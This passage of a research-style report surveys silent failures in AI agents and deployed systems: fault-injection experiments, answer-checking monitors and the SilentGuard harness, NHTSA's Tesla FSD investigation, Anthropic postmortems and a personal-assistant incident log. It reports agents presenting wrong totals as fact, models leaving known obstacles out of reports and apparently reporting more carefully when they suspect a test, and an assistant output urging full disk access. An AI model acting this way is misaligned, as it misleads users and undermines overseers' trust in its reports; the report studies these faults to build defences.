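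The 12% figure probably understates how often models noticed a problem, because it counts only those that searched again. Most answers included some caveat, and at least one suggested that the filter value might be wrong. But a caveat leaves the user to find the fault with less information than the agent had.

These figures cover only empty results. Li and colleagues didn't measure how often agents notice when a tool ignores a filter and returns a large, plausible number. Agents probably notice this less often than empty results, and experiments with deliberately damaged replies suggest the same.

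### Partial data and denied access

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, inserted faults themselves, so they knew what had gone wrong and what the right answer was. Their test environment, RetryRealistic, uses real files, databases and a local web server. Each of its 30 tasks requires a minimum of two to seven tool calls and has a second route to the answer in case the first fails.

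Four agents ran under nine types of fault, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, compared each final answer with the known correct answer and graded it as correct, a fabrication (a specific result that was wrong or unsupported), or an honest failure (the agent gave no result or said that the data were unavailable). The table shows six of the nine faults.

| Fault | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
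|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data is the clearest silent tool fault in the table. The tool reports success but leaves out some rows or, for some web replies, changes the numbers. The other faults, except malformed output, come with an error message.

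The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the danger. Of the 324 runs with this fault, the fault changed nothing in 84, for example because the reply had only one row, and was never triggered in another 17. If all the fabrications came from the remaining 223 runs, the rate among runs with damaged data was 56%.

Results also varied widely between the agents:

| Agent | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
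|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 55.2% | 18.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.0% | 18.1% | 62.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18.7% | 48.4% | 33.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 5.5% | 26.9% | 67.6% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 got nearly as many tasks right as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. An operator who compared the two only on correct answers would miss this difference. None of the four models is among the strongest of late 2026, and stronger models may fabricate less often.

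Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model. Fault type explained 6.1% of the variance in fabrication, and the model explained 3.8%. Both shares are small, so most of the variation must come from other things, such as the task or chance. The gap also depends heavily on one fault, partial data, which by a rough calculation from their figures accounts for about three-quarters of the variance that fault type explains. Fabrication rates for the other eight faults lie between 6% and 16%, a narrower range than that of the four models. Partial data is unusually dangerous, but among the other faults the choice of model probably matters more than the type of fault.

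The danger remains even with a better model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in only about 29 of its 525 runs, but about 22 of those involved partial data.

### Silent ingestion

Kaynar and colleagues attribute most of the fabrication to what they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data the first time it sees them, without retrying or mentioning a problem, and bases its answer on them. In one case, an agent received half of the rows, added them up correctly, and reported total revenue of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this, since the agent invented nothing, but the user still gets a wrong total stated as fact.

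Repeated failure doesn't seem to cause agents to fabricate results. As evidence, Kaynar and colleagues counted how often agents retried a call that had visibly failed. Agents fabricated in 20.7% of runs with at most one retry and in 7.0% of runs with three or more. These figures don't show that retrying prevents fabrication, because a call that returns partial data never visibly fails, so nearly all the partial-data runs fall into the low-retry group and raise its rate. In runs where permission was denied or a login was required, the rate stayed between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

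Kaynar and colleagues provide stronger evidence from an experiment that changed only the content of the tool's reply. At the same point in each of 27 tasks, they replaced the reply with partial data, a valid but empty result, or a statement that the data were unavailable.

| Reply | Fabrication | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 35.2% | 22.8% | 42.0% |
| Empty result | 19.8% | 24.7% | 55.6% |
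| Denial | 16.0% | 23.5% | 60.5% |

Since the tasks and tools were the same, the content of the reply must have caused the difference. The difference also fits Li and colleagues' view that a plausible wrong result is more dangerous than an empty one. The effect varied by model. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and in none with a denial, while Llama-3.1-8B fabricated in 37% with partial data and 33% with a denial.

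Honest failures were about equally common with all three replies. A clear denial mainly replaced fabrications with correct answers, presumably because it prompted the agents to look for the second route. So a tool that reports its own failure can improve the final answer as well as make the failure visible.

Denied permissions led to many honest failures in the main experiment, at least partly because a rule stopped agents from changing file permissions. When Kaynar and colleagues lifted the rule, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers on those tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%.

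### A monitor that checks answers against tool results

Kaynar and colleagues then added a monitor that runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents' models. After an error message appears, the monitor reviews each step and can send the agent a correction, such as to stop repeating a call that will never work.

The monitor also checks the final answer. An early version simply asked the model whether the answer was fabricated, and it rejected almost as many correct answers as wrong ones (39 and 46). The final version relies mostly on ordinary code:

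1. It looks for the answer's main figures in the tool results and objects if none of them appears there.
2. If the answer contains no figure to check, it asks the agent to restate its result.
3. If the task asks for a sum, average or count, it recalculates the value from the rows that the agent received.
4. Only then does it ask the model whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task.

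After an objection, the agent may revise its answer once and submit it again, so a mistaken objection doesn't necessarily prevent a correct answer. The table compares the monitor with three other versions of the experiment.

| Version | Correct | Fabrication, all faults | Fabrication, partial data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 45.6% | 17.3% | 38.3% |
| Full monitor | 56.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% |
| Monitor without step 4 | 54.7% | 13.4% | 40.7% |
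| No monitor, instruction to be honest | 44.9% | 13.7% | 40% |
| No monitor, no written reasoning | 45.5% | 25.6% | 52% |

The full monitor reduced fabrication for every agent and raised the share of correct answers for all but Claude Haiku 4.5, whose share fell by 5.7 percentage points. The monitor made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, for agents that took 11 steps.

The monitor helped least with partial data. Its reviews start only after an error message, and partial data produce none, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs. Its checks on the final answer compare it with the data the agent received, so if half the rows are missing, the sum of the other half passes. Partial data caused about a third of fabrications without the monitor and nearly half of those that remained with it.

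Extra queries, like those in Dip and colleagues' harness, can catch missing rows. For example, if an agent receives 20 rows from a table, it can detect the fault by checking that number against the database's reported total of 40.

The honesty instruction was to report unavailable data and never state a value that no tool had returned. It reduced fabrication after denied permissions from 15% to 6%, but had no effect when data were partial. An agent that doesn't know its data are incomplete can follow the instruction and still give a wrong total.

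Written reasoning did reduce fabrication when tools returned partial data. Agents fabricated 38% of the time with it and 52% without it, but got just as many tasks right either way. At least some of the partial replies must therefore have contained a clue that agents could notice by writing out their reasoning first.

### Missing fields in scientific databases

Researchers can find partial data without inserting faults. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) looked for it in ToolUniverse, a collection of scientific tools for AI agents. Most of these tools are wrappers, short programs that pass an agent's request to a database's programming interface (API) and return the reply in a simpler form. Information can be lost when the wrapper passes on the request or when it simplifies the reply.

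Language models compared each database's website, API and wrapper, and wrote tests for the differences. A manual check of 198 tests of 15 databases confirmed 91 failures. The API was responsible for 52 of them, for instance because it left out something that the website shows, and the wrapper was responsible for 25. The most common problem was missing data or fields, which occurred 38 times.

Some examples show how a successful reply can mislead:

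- A database of molecular structures has more than 61,000 entries, but a search returns at most 1,000. An agent may take those 1,000 for the full set.
- A wrapper for a database of microbial genomes leaves out the measures of genome quality, so good and bad genomes look alike.
- A database of gene activity returns values without their unit, and the agent has to guess which of two units applies.
- A database of protein binding sites reports scores as −10 × log₁₀(q), where a smaller q means stronger statistical evidence. A score of 500 therefore means q = 10⁻⁵⁰. An agent read it as a raw count.

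In the last case the reply was complete and the agent misread it. Such errors were uncommon here, but Singh and colleagues mostly tested single tools with simple requests. The agent generally reported visible problems, such as a failed login, but often didn't mention that results might be incomplete.

In the audit, 91 of 198 tests of scientific tools failed, but this does not mean that 46% of calls to such tools fail. Singh and colleagues wrote the tests to confirm suspected faults, and they warn against reading the counts as typical rates. They also describe their choice of databases once as random and once as based on documented problems. Some of the 91 cases are missing functions, such as an analysis that the website offers and the API does not. An agent could easily report such a gap, so it is a weaker example of silent failure than a missing field. The audit is still good evidence that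 databases in real use return incomplete replies marked as successful, and that the cause is often a few lines of fixable code.

### Obstacles that agents leave out of their reports

An agent can also receive a clear error and fail to report it, which makes the tool fault silent for the user. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), its newest models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, scored about the same as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception".

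The omissions are a different problem from silent ingestion. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's summary, which describes the omitted obstacles as "known". A model that has detected a missing file could report it, whereas the agents with partial data lacked that information.

This may be why instructions work better here. OpenAI says that instructions added to Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. Kaynar and colleagues' instruction to be honest likewise worked best after visible errors. A developer who uses the same models without the Codex instructions would not get that benefit automatically. They could instead have the harness attach its existing list of failed calls to every final answer, so the user would see the missing file even if the model's answer omitted it.

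The rates in ordinary use could also differ from those in OpenAI's tests. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than its predecessor did. If the model reports obstacles more carefully when it suspects a test, users will encounter omissions at a higher rate than OpenAI measured.

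## Investigations and incident records from deployed systems

Regulators' investigations and postmortems, which engineers write after something goes wrong, provide evidence of how people discover that a system in ordinary use has failed without raising an alarm. Experiments can show that such failures happen, but not how people discover them in ordinary use.

### NHTSA's investigation of Tesla

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver remains responsible for watching the road. In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar and relying on cameras alone. It also installed software meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and warn the driver. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, is investigating whether the software fails to detect poor visibility caused by glare, fog or airborne dust, or warns the driver too late.

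On 18 March 2026, NHTSA issued two summaries titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*. One closed a preliminary evaluation, and the other opened a deeper "engineering analysis", EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-2021 | Tesla begins its move to cameras alone and installs the degradation detector |
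| 28 November 2023 | The fatal crash happens |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla reports that crash to NHTSA |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla starts work on an update to the detector |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens the preliminary evaluation, citing four crash reports |
| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA opens EA26002, with nine crashes and six more incidents to analyse |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 further requests |
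| 12 August 2026 | Tesla's answers are due |

According to NHTSA, the detector either did not recognize common conditions that impaired the cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes of this kind, and in each, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

An alert just before impact does little good at high speed. The car in the hazy-camera example at the start of this report needs 94 m to stop from 108 km/h if the driver reacts within one second, and at that speed it covers 94 m in 3.1 seconds. If the alert came two seconds before impact, the car would still hit a stopped vehicle at about 79 km/h. A driver who trusts the system and takes three seconds to look up and brake needs 154 m, so the alert has to come at least 5.1 seconds before impact.

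Tesla told NHTSA that its update to the detector "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. The update might not have prevented those three, since a slightly earlier alert might only have reduced the speed of impact. The estimate also implies that the update would probably not have helped in the other six. NHTSA doesn't explain why, but the updated detector might still miss those conditions or recognize them too late. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. Its concerns cover both the original and updated detectors.

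### Questions about thresholds and alerts

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), the July letter, requires Tesla to report three time intervals for each type and severity of poor visibility: from when the obstruction first comes into view to when the software recognizes it, from recognition to the alert, and from the alert to when FSD disengages.

For every crash, NHTSA also wants the number and type of visibility alerts and the time between the last alert and the impact. One type is "non-driver facing", which could distinguish a detector that missed the fog from one that detected it when the system did not alert the driver. The driver would get no warning in either case, but the two faults need different repairs.

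Several requests concern the trade-off between false alarms and missed detections. NHTSA asks for the confidence value that triggers each alert, and for counts of correct alerts, false alarms and misses for two versions of the detector. It also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more misses. NHTSA could use these figures to see whether the detector fails to distinguish haze from clear air or whether Tesla set the alert threshold too high.

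In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its reasons and for any studies of the effect on drivers. Even if the system detects degradation on time, a driver who is looking at the road could easily miss a silent yellow alert. NHTSA has not said whether this change contributed to any of the crashes.

### Tesla's case for cameras alone

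Tesla argues that better image processing solves the problem. On an earnings call in April 2025, it said that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the software works from each pixel's raw light readings instead of a processed image. This could plausibly recover detail that ordinary processing discards in bright sun. But the investigation also covers dust and fog, and the software can't recover a truck if dust keeps its light from reaching the camera. NHTSA has asked for the test results.

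A second argument relies on the fleet's experience. In a post quoted in NHTSA's letter, Tesla said that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, so FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter". But a company can learn from rare failures only if it can find them in its data, and Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels had prevented it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes in which FSD was engaged.

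The third argument is that no suitable radar existed. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the electric-car site Electrek, says that Tesla chief executive Elon Musk overruled engineers who warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras. According to this second-hand account, he later conceded in private messages that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but maintained that no good enough radar was available. NHTSA may learn more from an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the detector's design, though what Tesla's engineers concluded can't be inferred from the title alone.

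Radar would not guarantee a warning either. In the track tests, one car with both radar and a camera lost its emergency braking about 15 minutes before it reported a fault. Still, radar passes through fog and dust much better than visible light, so a car with both sensors may detect that they disagree.

As of early December 2026, EA26002 is still open. NHTSA has not found the detector defective, and the investigation has not led to a recall. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* notes that an engineering analysis usually takes up to 18 months, which would mean September 2027 for this one. According to the article, NHTSA then either closes the case or pushes for a recall. The article's title and its confidence that the case will end in a recall go further than the official documents.

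### Lower-quality answers from Claude

On 16 June 2026, about 10% of requests to several of Anthropic's Claude models began to fail with errors. Anthropic announced an investigation six minutes later, according to its *Elevated errors across many models* (2026). In August 2025, a fault had affected up to 16% of requests to one model, but those requests still returned answers. *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's log of that incident, shows that the fault began on 5 August and that Anthropic opened an incident about four weeks later, in early September.

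Anthropic has since published two postmortems about lower answer quality. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) covers faults in the systems that run its models. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) covers changes to the coding agent Claude Code and two related products.

| Fault | Effect | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Worse answers from Claude Sonnet 4 | 5 August 2025 | First fix on 4 September, complete on 18 September |
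| Wrong server settings | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 |
| Compiler bug | The most probable next word sometimes went missing | Late August 2025 | 4 to 12 September, depending on the model |
| Lower default reasoning effort | Less thorough work | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| Repeated deletion of earlier reasoning | Forgetfulness and repetition | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 |
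| Word limits in the model's instructions | Worse code | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 |

The misrouting at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon's cloud service the share peaked at 0.18%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. These figures measure misrouting rather than wrong answers, and Anthropic doesn't report how much worse the misrouted answers were.

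The routing was also "sticky", so once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages in the conversation usually went to the same server. Some users therefore got a series of poor answers while others noticed nothing, a difference that an average over all users does not show.

The compiler bug affected the step that selects each word of Claude's output. The model assigns a probability to every candidate word, and software picks at random from the most probable ones. To save time, Anthropic used an approximate method to find these, and the bug sometimes made it leave out the most probable word. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the problem until engineers removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time, and switching on debugging tools could also change the result.

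### Why Anthropic's evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic says its evaluations were not sensitive enough and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The early misrouting would also have been hard to detect from an average score, as an invented example shows. Suppose Claude answers 90% of test questions correctly on the right servers and 60% on the wrong ones. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, overall accuracy drops by 0.24 percentage points. Distinguishing this drop from chance, at three times the sampling error, would take about 140,000 questions. If 16% are misrouted, the drop is 4.8 points and about 500 questions would be enough, but only if they were routed the same way as customers' requests, because a test sent directly to a healthy server would show no drop.

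User complaints rose sharply on 29 August, but the three bugs caused different symptoms on different platforms, and Anthropic had no good way to connect the complaints to a routine change in its traffic. Privacy controls also made the faulty answers harder to find, because they prevented engineers from reading most conversations that users had not reported.

Anthropic has since developed more sensitive evaluations and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve customers. It also replaced the approximate method with an exact one and added a test for unexpected characters. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the commenter Mike Hearn, who criticized an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code automatically. His criticism is fair for the compiler bug, because a test comparing the approximate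 method with an exact one could have caught it directly, while an average score might hardly have changed.

### The April 2026 postmortem

The 2026 faults were in the software around the model, so evaluations of the model's servers could have shown normal results throughout. Anthropic deliberately reduced the reasoning effort because the higher setting sometimes made the program appear frozen, and it announced the change inside the product. This change is therefore a weak example of silent degradation, although most users kept the new default.

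The deletion of earlier reasoning is a much better example. When a session had been idle for over an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, to make resuming the session cheaper. Instead, it deleted reasoning on every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made earlier choices. The change had passed human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff. The bug appeared only after an hour's pause, and an unrelated display change hid it in most command-line sessions. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause.

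Anthropic later gave the faulty code to two of its models for review, with the related code needed for context. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but the older Opus 4.6 did not. The test covered only one bug, and the reviewers knew there was something to find, but the result suggests that better models may catch some silent faults before release.

The word limits were instructions for Claude to keep its final responses under 100 words unless a task needed more. Several weeks of testing showed no decline. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The earlier tests had apparently not included the kind of task affected. Anthropic now runs the broader set for every change to these instructions and releases risky changes gradually.

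In both years Anthropic credited users' reports with helping it find the faults, but in early March it struggled to tell complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. Waiting for complaints to accumulate also risks losing users. Fortune (2026) reported that some heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions, and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called Claude Code "unusable for complex engineering tasks".

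These postmortems don't show that Anthropic has more faults of this kind than its competitors, because providers that publish no postmortems may have just as many.

### An agent that turned an error into news

Wu studied a much smaller system, a personal assistant that runs on a single Mac and messages its user through chat apps. It has about 40 scheduled jobs, such as a nightly digest of the user's notes, and calls language models from eight providers. By June 2026 it had 4,286 unit tests and 827 other automated checks. Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu recorded 22 incidents in which something failed while the automated indicators stayed green.

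In the most striking case, an error message became a news story:

1. A malformed character in some scraped text cut short a request to a language model.
2. The server rejected the request and returned an error.
3. A logging function printed the error to the channel from which the next program read its data.
4. That program stored "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" as if it were a summary of the user's notes.
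5. Another model, which had instructions to find themes in the summaries, wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the assistant sent it to the user.

Hugging Face is a real website that hosts AI models, but the crisis did not exist. Changing a few characters to send log messages to a separate channel broke the chain.

In the experiments with injected tool faults, agents fabricated less after a clear denial than after partial data. Wu's case suggests that an explicit error helps only if it is presented to the model as an error. Wu's model received the error in place of notes, and a model that has to find a theme will probably find one even in an error message.

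Three other incidents also produced false content. In one, the assistant saved a system alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked about something else 36 minutes later, the model's reply included a supposed follow-up to the alert, with an instruction to give a system program full access to the disk, which could have weakened the computer's security. In another, a weekly review failed, and a simple backup script, not a language model, filled the message with leftover headings and recorded that the model had worked.

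### How long the failures lasted and who found them

Wu reports that the failures stayed silent for 13 hours to 60 days. In the 13-hour case, the agent wrote notes to a file whose name had a special meaning for the system. This switched on a mode in which the model answered every message with a short code. Another component removed the code before sending the reply, so the user received nothing, although every component was working as designed.

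In the 60-day case, macOS was blocking a scheduled backup job's access to an external drive. It was also blocking the diagnostic tools, which returned empty results that the system recorded as normal. Wu elsewhere calls this a 60-day investigation, so people probably spent part of that time diagnosing a problem they already knew about. The lower limit isn't exact either, since the record includes a nine-hour outage during which three separate alarms failed.

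People who read the assistant's messages caught about 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that a digest looked shallow or had not arrived. Unit tests caught almost none, partly because Wu chose silent failures, which excludes any that a test caught at once. The 70% may be high for ordinary use, because the operator set aside half an hour a week to read the output critically, which few users would do.

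Wu also examined whether the system's regular audits, which run the 827 checks, could have prevented the first 15 incidents. The audits would have fully caught none of them in advance and given partial warning of two. With the checks Wu added after each incident, the audits would at least partly block a repeat of 13 of the 15 incidents (87%). This figure is a judgment about the new checks, not a count of repeats they stopped. An incident that an audit had prevented would not be on the list, so the finding that audits fully caught none has the same limitation as the result for unit tests.

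In 12 of the 15 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem, so running the existing checks more often would not have helped. For months, 67 of the checks ran an empty piece of code and reported success. Wu discovered this after deliberately breaking something to test a new check, which did not report the fault. Any alarm that never sounds is worth testing in the same way.

### What incident records leave out

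Incident records count a system's failures but not its successes, so they can't show how often it fails. If warnings from Tesla's detector had prevented 91 crashes besides the nine recorded, it would have failed in 9% of such cases; if they had prevented 8,991, it would have failed in 0.1%. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would let the agency calculate crashes per mile. To judge the detector, the agency would also need to know how many of those miles were in glare, fog or dust, and how often human drivers crash in the same conditions.

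The recorded failures are also not a random sample. NHTSA's letter defines a crash as part of the investigation if the car detected poor visibility, a later assessment identified it, or a consumer alleged it. If the car doesn't detect the poor visibility, inclusion depends on a later assessment or a consumer's allegation, so the most silent failures are the easiest to overlook. Seven of the nine crashes came from mandatory company reports or the media, and two from Tesla's responses. NHTSA lists no complaints from vehicle owners, and it believes the gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

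The public may learn little even from a reported crash. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two US crashes in which Teslas stood still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged. Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports, so the cars might have stopped because of a false alarm, a correctly detected fault or something unrelated to the sensors. Designers therefore can't learn from these reports how dangerous it is for a car to stop on a motorway when its cameras degrade.

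The people who explain a failure often built the system that failed. Tesla itself estimated that its update might have affected three of nine crashes, and Anthropic measured the effects of its own bugs. Wu classified the 22 incidents with help from Claude, which had also helped build the assistant and draft the paper. No independent reviewer repeated the classification, but Wu published all 22 postmortems, so outsiders can check them.

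Undiscovered failures are missing from the record, which makes silent periods look shorter than they are. Suppose a system runs for 90 days and new faults begin at a steady rate. People discover half of the faults 5 days after they begin and the other half after 200 days. By day 90 they will have found nearly all the faults in the first half and none in the second, so the record will show an average silence of 5 days when the true average is about 100. Wu's assistant had been running for only about three months when the last of the 22 incidents occurred, so the study could not have recorded a silence much longer than that.

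## Trials of designs that warn, withhold or reduce function

An alarm prevents harm only if a person or program responds to it. Incident records rarely show what a different response would have achieved, but an experimenter can repeat the same fault and change only the response. Dip and colleagues did this with SilentGuard, their harness that checks tool results with extra queries. The share of wrong answers ranged from 70% to under 2%, depending on what the harness did after a failed check.

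### How SilentGuard checks a count

In the main test, agents had to find how many of the 400 synthetic records in a catalogue met two or three conditions. The catalogue returned only a number, so an agent couldn't check the result by reading the records. In the faulted runs, the catalogue returned a success code with every reply and repeated the same fault on every call.

SilentGuard relies on simple arithmetic. Any record either meets a condition or fails it, so

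records that meet it + records that fail it = records counted without that condition.

Suppose 150 records have passed quality control and 60 of them come from tumours. The harness runs the agent's query, then the same query with "not from a tumour", and then the query with no tumour condition.

| What the service does | Tumour | Not tumour | Without the condition | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works correctly | 60 | 90 | 150 | 60 + 90 = 150, passes |
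| Ignores the tumour condition | 150 | 150 | 150 | 300 ≠ 150, fails |
| Never reports more than 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 ≠ 5, fails |
| Adds 1 to every count | 61 | 91 | 151 | 152 ≠ 151, fails |
| Counts "tumour-adjacent" as "tumour" | 72 | 78 | 150 | 72 + 78 = 150, passes |

The last count is wrong, but the check can't detect it because the service makes the same mistake in both queries.

A service may also ignore the first condition and apply the last, so the harness repeats the test for every condition. With three conditions, this takes six extra queries. Checking the conditions in random order and stopping at the first failure caught the same share of faulty results (97.2%) and took an average of 2.3 extra queries per faulty result.

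When a result fails the check, the harness resends the original request once. If the new result also fails, the harness removes the count and tells the agent that the count could not be verified. The agent may try another query, but the harness accepts only a count that has passed the check. After two rejections, it answers that the count cannot be determined.

For tools that allow no exact test, SilentGuard uses rules learned from normal replies, such as that a price is always positive. These rules can be wrong, so SilentGuard adds a warning to a reply that breaks one but leaves the reply visible.

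### Warning, permission and withholding

The table gives averages for seven open models under six types of fault. In the remaining faulted runs, the agent gave no count.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong, with a fault | Range across models | Correct, with a fault | Correct, no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 32–87% | 16.4% | 84.9% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 19–87% | 14.1% | 86.3% |
| Warning and permission to abstain | 18.2% | 0–59% | 5.0% | 83.5% |
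| Withholding (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 0–4% | 2.4% | 84.9% |

The warning changed little, although the agents clearly noticed it. Their stated confidence fell from 1.00 on fault-free runs to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. The grading gives no credit for such a caveat, which makes a wrong number somewhat better for a human reader. But a program that extracts the number will usually drop the caveat.

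Allowing agents to abstain worked only when combined with evidence. When a prompt warned agents about faulty services and allowed them to answer "cannot be determined", but the harness gave them no check results, 73.3% of answers were still wrong. Dip and colleagues found the same with a second model acting as a judge. When the harness blocked every result the judge distrusted, 70.8% of answers were wrong if the judge had seen only the reply, and 6.1% if it had also seen the extra queries. When the judge saw the queries but could only advise the agent, 71.2% of answers were wrong. The judge also distrusted results in 13.9% of fault-free runs, while the count identity raised no false alarms.

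A trial at IBM seems to contradict this, because advice alone helped there. In *Agent Lifecycle Toolkit (ALTK)*, Wright, Tsay and colleagues (2026) describe a component in which a model reads each tool reply, judges whether it accomplished the request, and passes its verdict to the agent. On database questions, this nearly doubled one measure of how often agents fully or partly succeeded. Advice probably helped because the errors were easier to recognize. The paper's examples are replies with a success code and a text such as "Service under maintenance", which a model can identify as errors just by reading them, whereas it can't identify a wrong count that way.

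Withholding also reduced correct answers under faults from 16.4% to 2.4%. Most of that loss probably comes from one fault, in which the catalogue ignored the word "not". The agent's own query seldom contained "not", so its count was usually right, and unguarded agents were wrong in only 6.2% of these runs. But SilentGuard's negated queries returned wrong results, so the check failed and the harness withheld a correct count.

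### Newer models and real services

Dip and colleagues repeated part of the trial with three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which is older than the GPT-6.2 models but much stronger than most of the open models.

| Response | Sol, wrong | Terra, wrong | Luna, wrong | Correct with no fault, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.4% | 62.3% | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Warning | 11.3% | 53.9% | 63.2% | 71.8% |
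| Warning and permission to abstain | 2.3% | 35.9% | 45.1% | 78.7% |
| Models run the check themselves | 2.5% | 3.9% | 6.9% | 20.4% |
| SilentGuard | 0.0% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 98.1% |

Sol was the best unguarded model on fault-free tasks and the worst on faulty ones. It responded well to warnings, but Luna did not. When the models had to run the check themselves, they gave few wrong answers but apparently also refused most fault-free tasks. The biotechnology company Genentech ran these tests on an internal platform and does not release the logs, so outsiders can't recount the answers.

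Real services had similar faults. Of 15 public research services, 11 had at least one silent fault, and ten of them ignored a filter whose name was plausible but wrong. A request with such a filter to ChEMBL, a chemistry database, returned 2,921,148 records instead of the correct 4,225.

The researchers then gave agents documentation for nine of the services with one filter name slightly wrong. SilentGuard reduced wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3% for the open models, and from 57.8% to 8.9% for GPT-5.6. The open models' correct answers rose from 3.5% to 69.5%, because here an agent could recover by correcting its request.

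The count identity contributed little to this result. SilentGuard also rejects any request with a parameter that is not on the service's published list, and with that check alone, 21.0% of answers were wrong. The check works much like the schema fix for the people-search service. A developer could therefore get most of the benefit on documented services with a far simpler harness.

The parameter check misses invalid values in valid parameters. When the documentation for iNaturalist, a database of wildlife sightings, gave the wrong date format, the service ignored the date, and every answer given with the parameter check in place was wrong. SilentGuard's additional test for such cases changes the filter's value and treats an unchanged count as suspicious. This reduced wrong answers to 20.0%, but only 2.9% of responses were correct, and most of the rest were abstentions.

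### Faults that pass the check

To test SilentGuard on unfamiliar faults, Dip and colleagues wrote six new fault types after finalizing the design. They ran 36 tasks of each type through the harness without a language model and compared SilentGuard with "auto-repair", which recalculates a suspicious count in a different way.

| Harness | Wrong | Correct | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 132 | 84 | 0 |
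| SilentGuard | 53 | 41 | 122 |
| Auto-repair | 102 | 79 | 35 |

All 53 wrong answers under SilentGuard came from faults that the count identity can't detect. Auto-repair also marked 49 of its wrong answers as verified, which is arguably worse than having no guard. It had looked much better on the six original faults, with 57.3% of answers correct and only 3.0% wrong, so a developer who tested only familiar faults would probably have chosen it.

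If each correct answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses λ points, SilentGuard outscores auto-repair on the original faults only when λ is above about 44. On the new faults, it does so whenever λ is above 0.8.

Checks that query the same service cannot catch some errors. In one test, the catalogue inflated its counts but kept the identity true, and the full check caught only 2.8% of the wrong results. An agent can also send the wrong query. The researchers replayed 60 wrong answers from the real services, and in 38 of them the agent's query passed the identity but was not the one the task required.

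The identity can also fail when nothing is wrong. A record with a blank tumour field may count as neither "tumour" nor "not tumour", so the two counts fall short of the total. In a live database, the total can change between queries.

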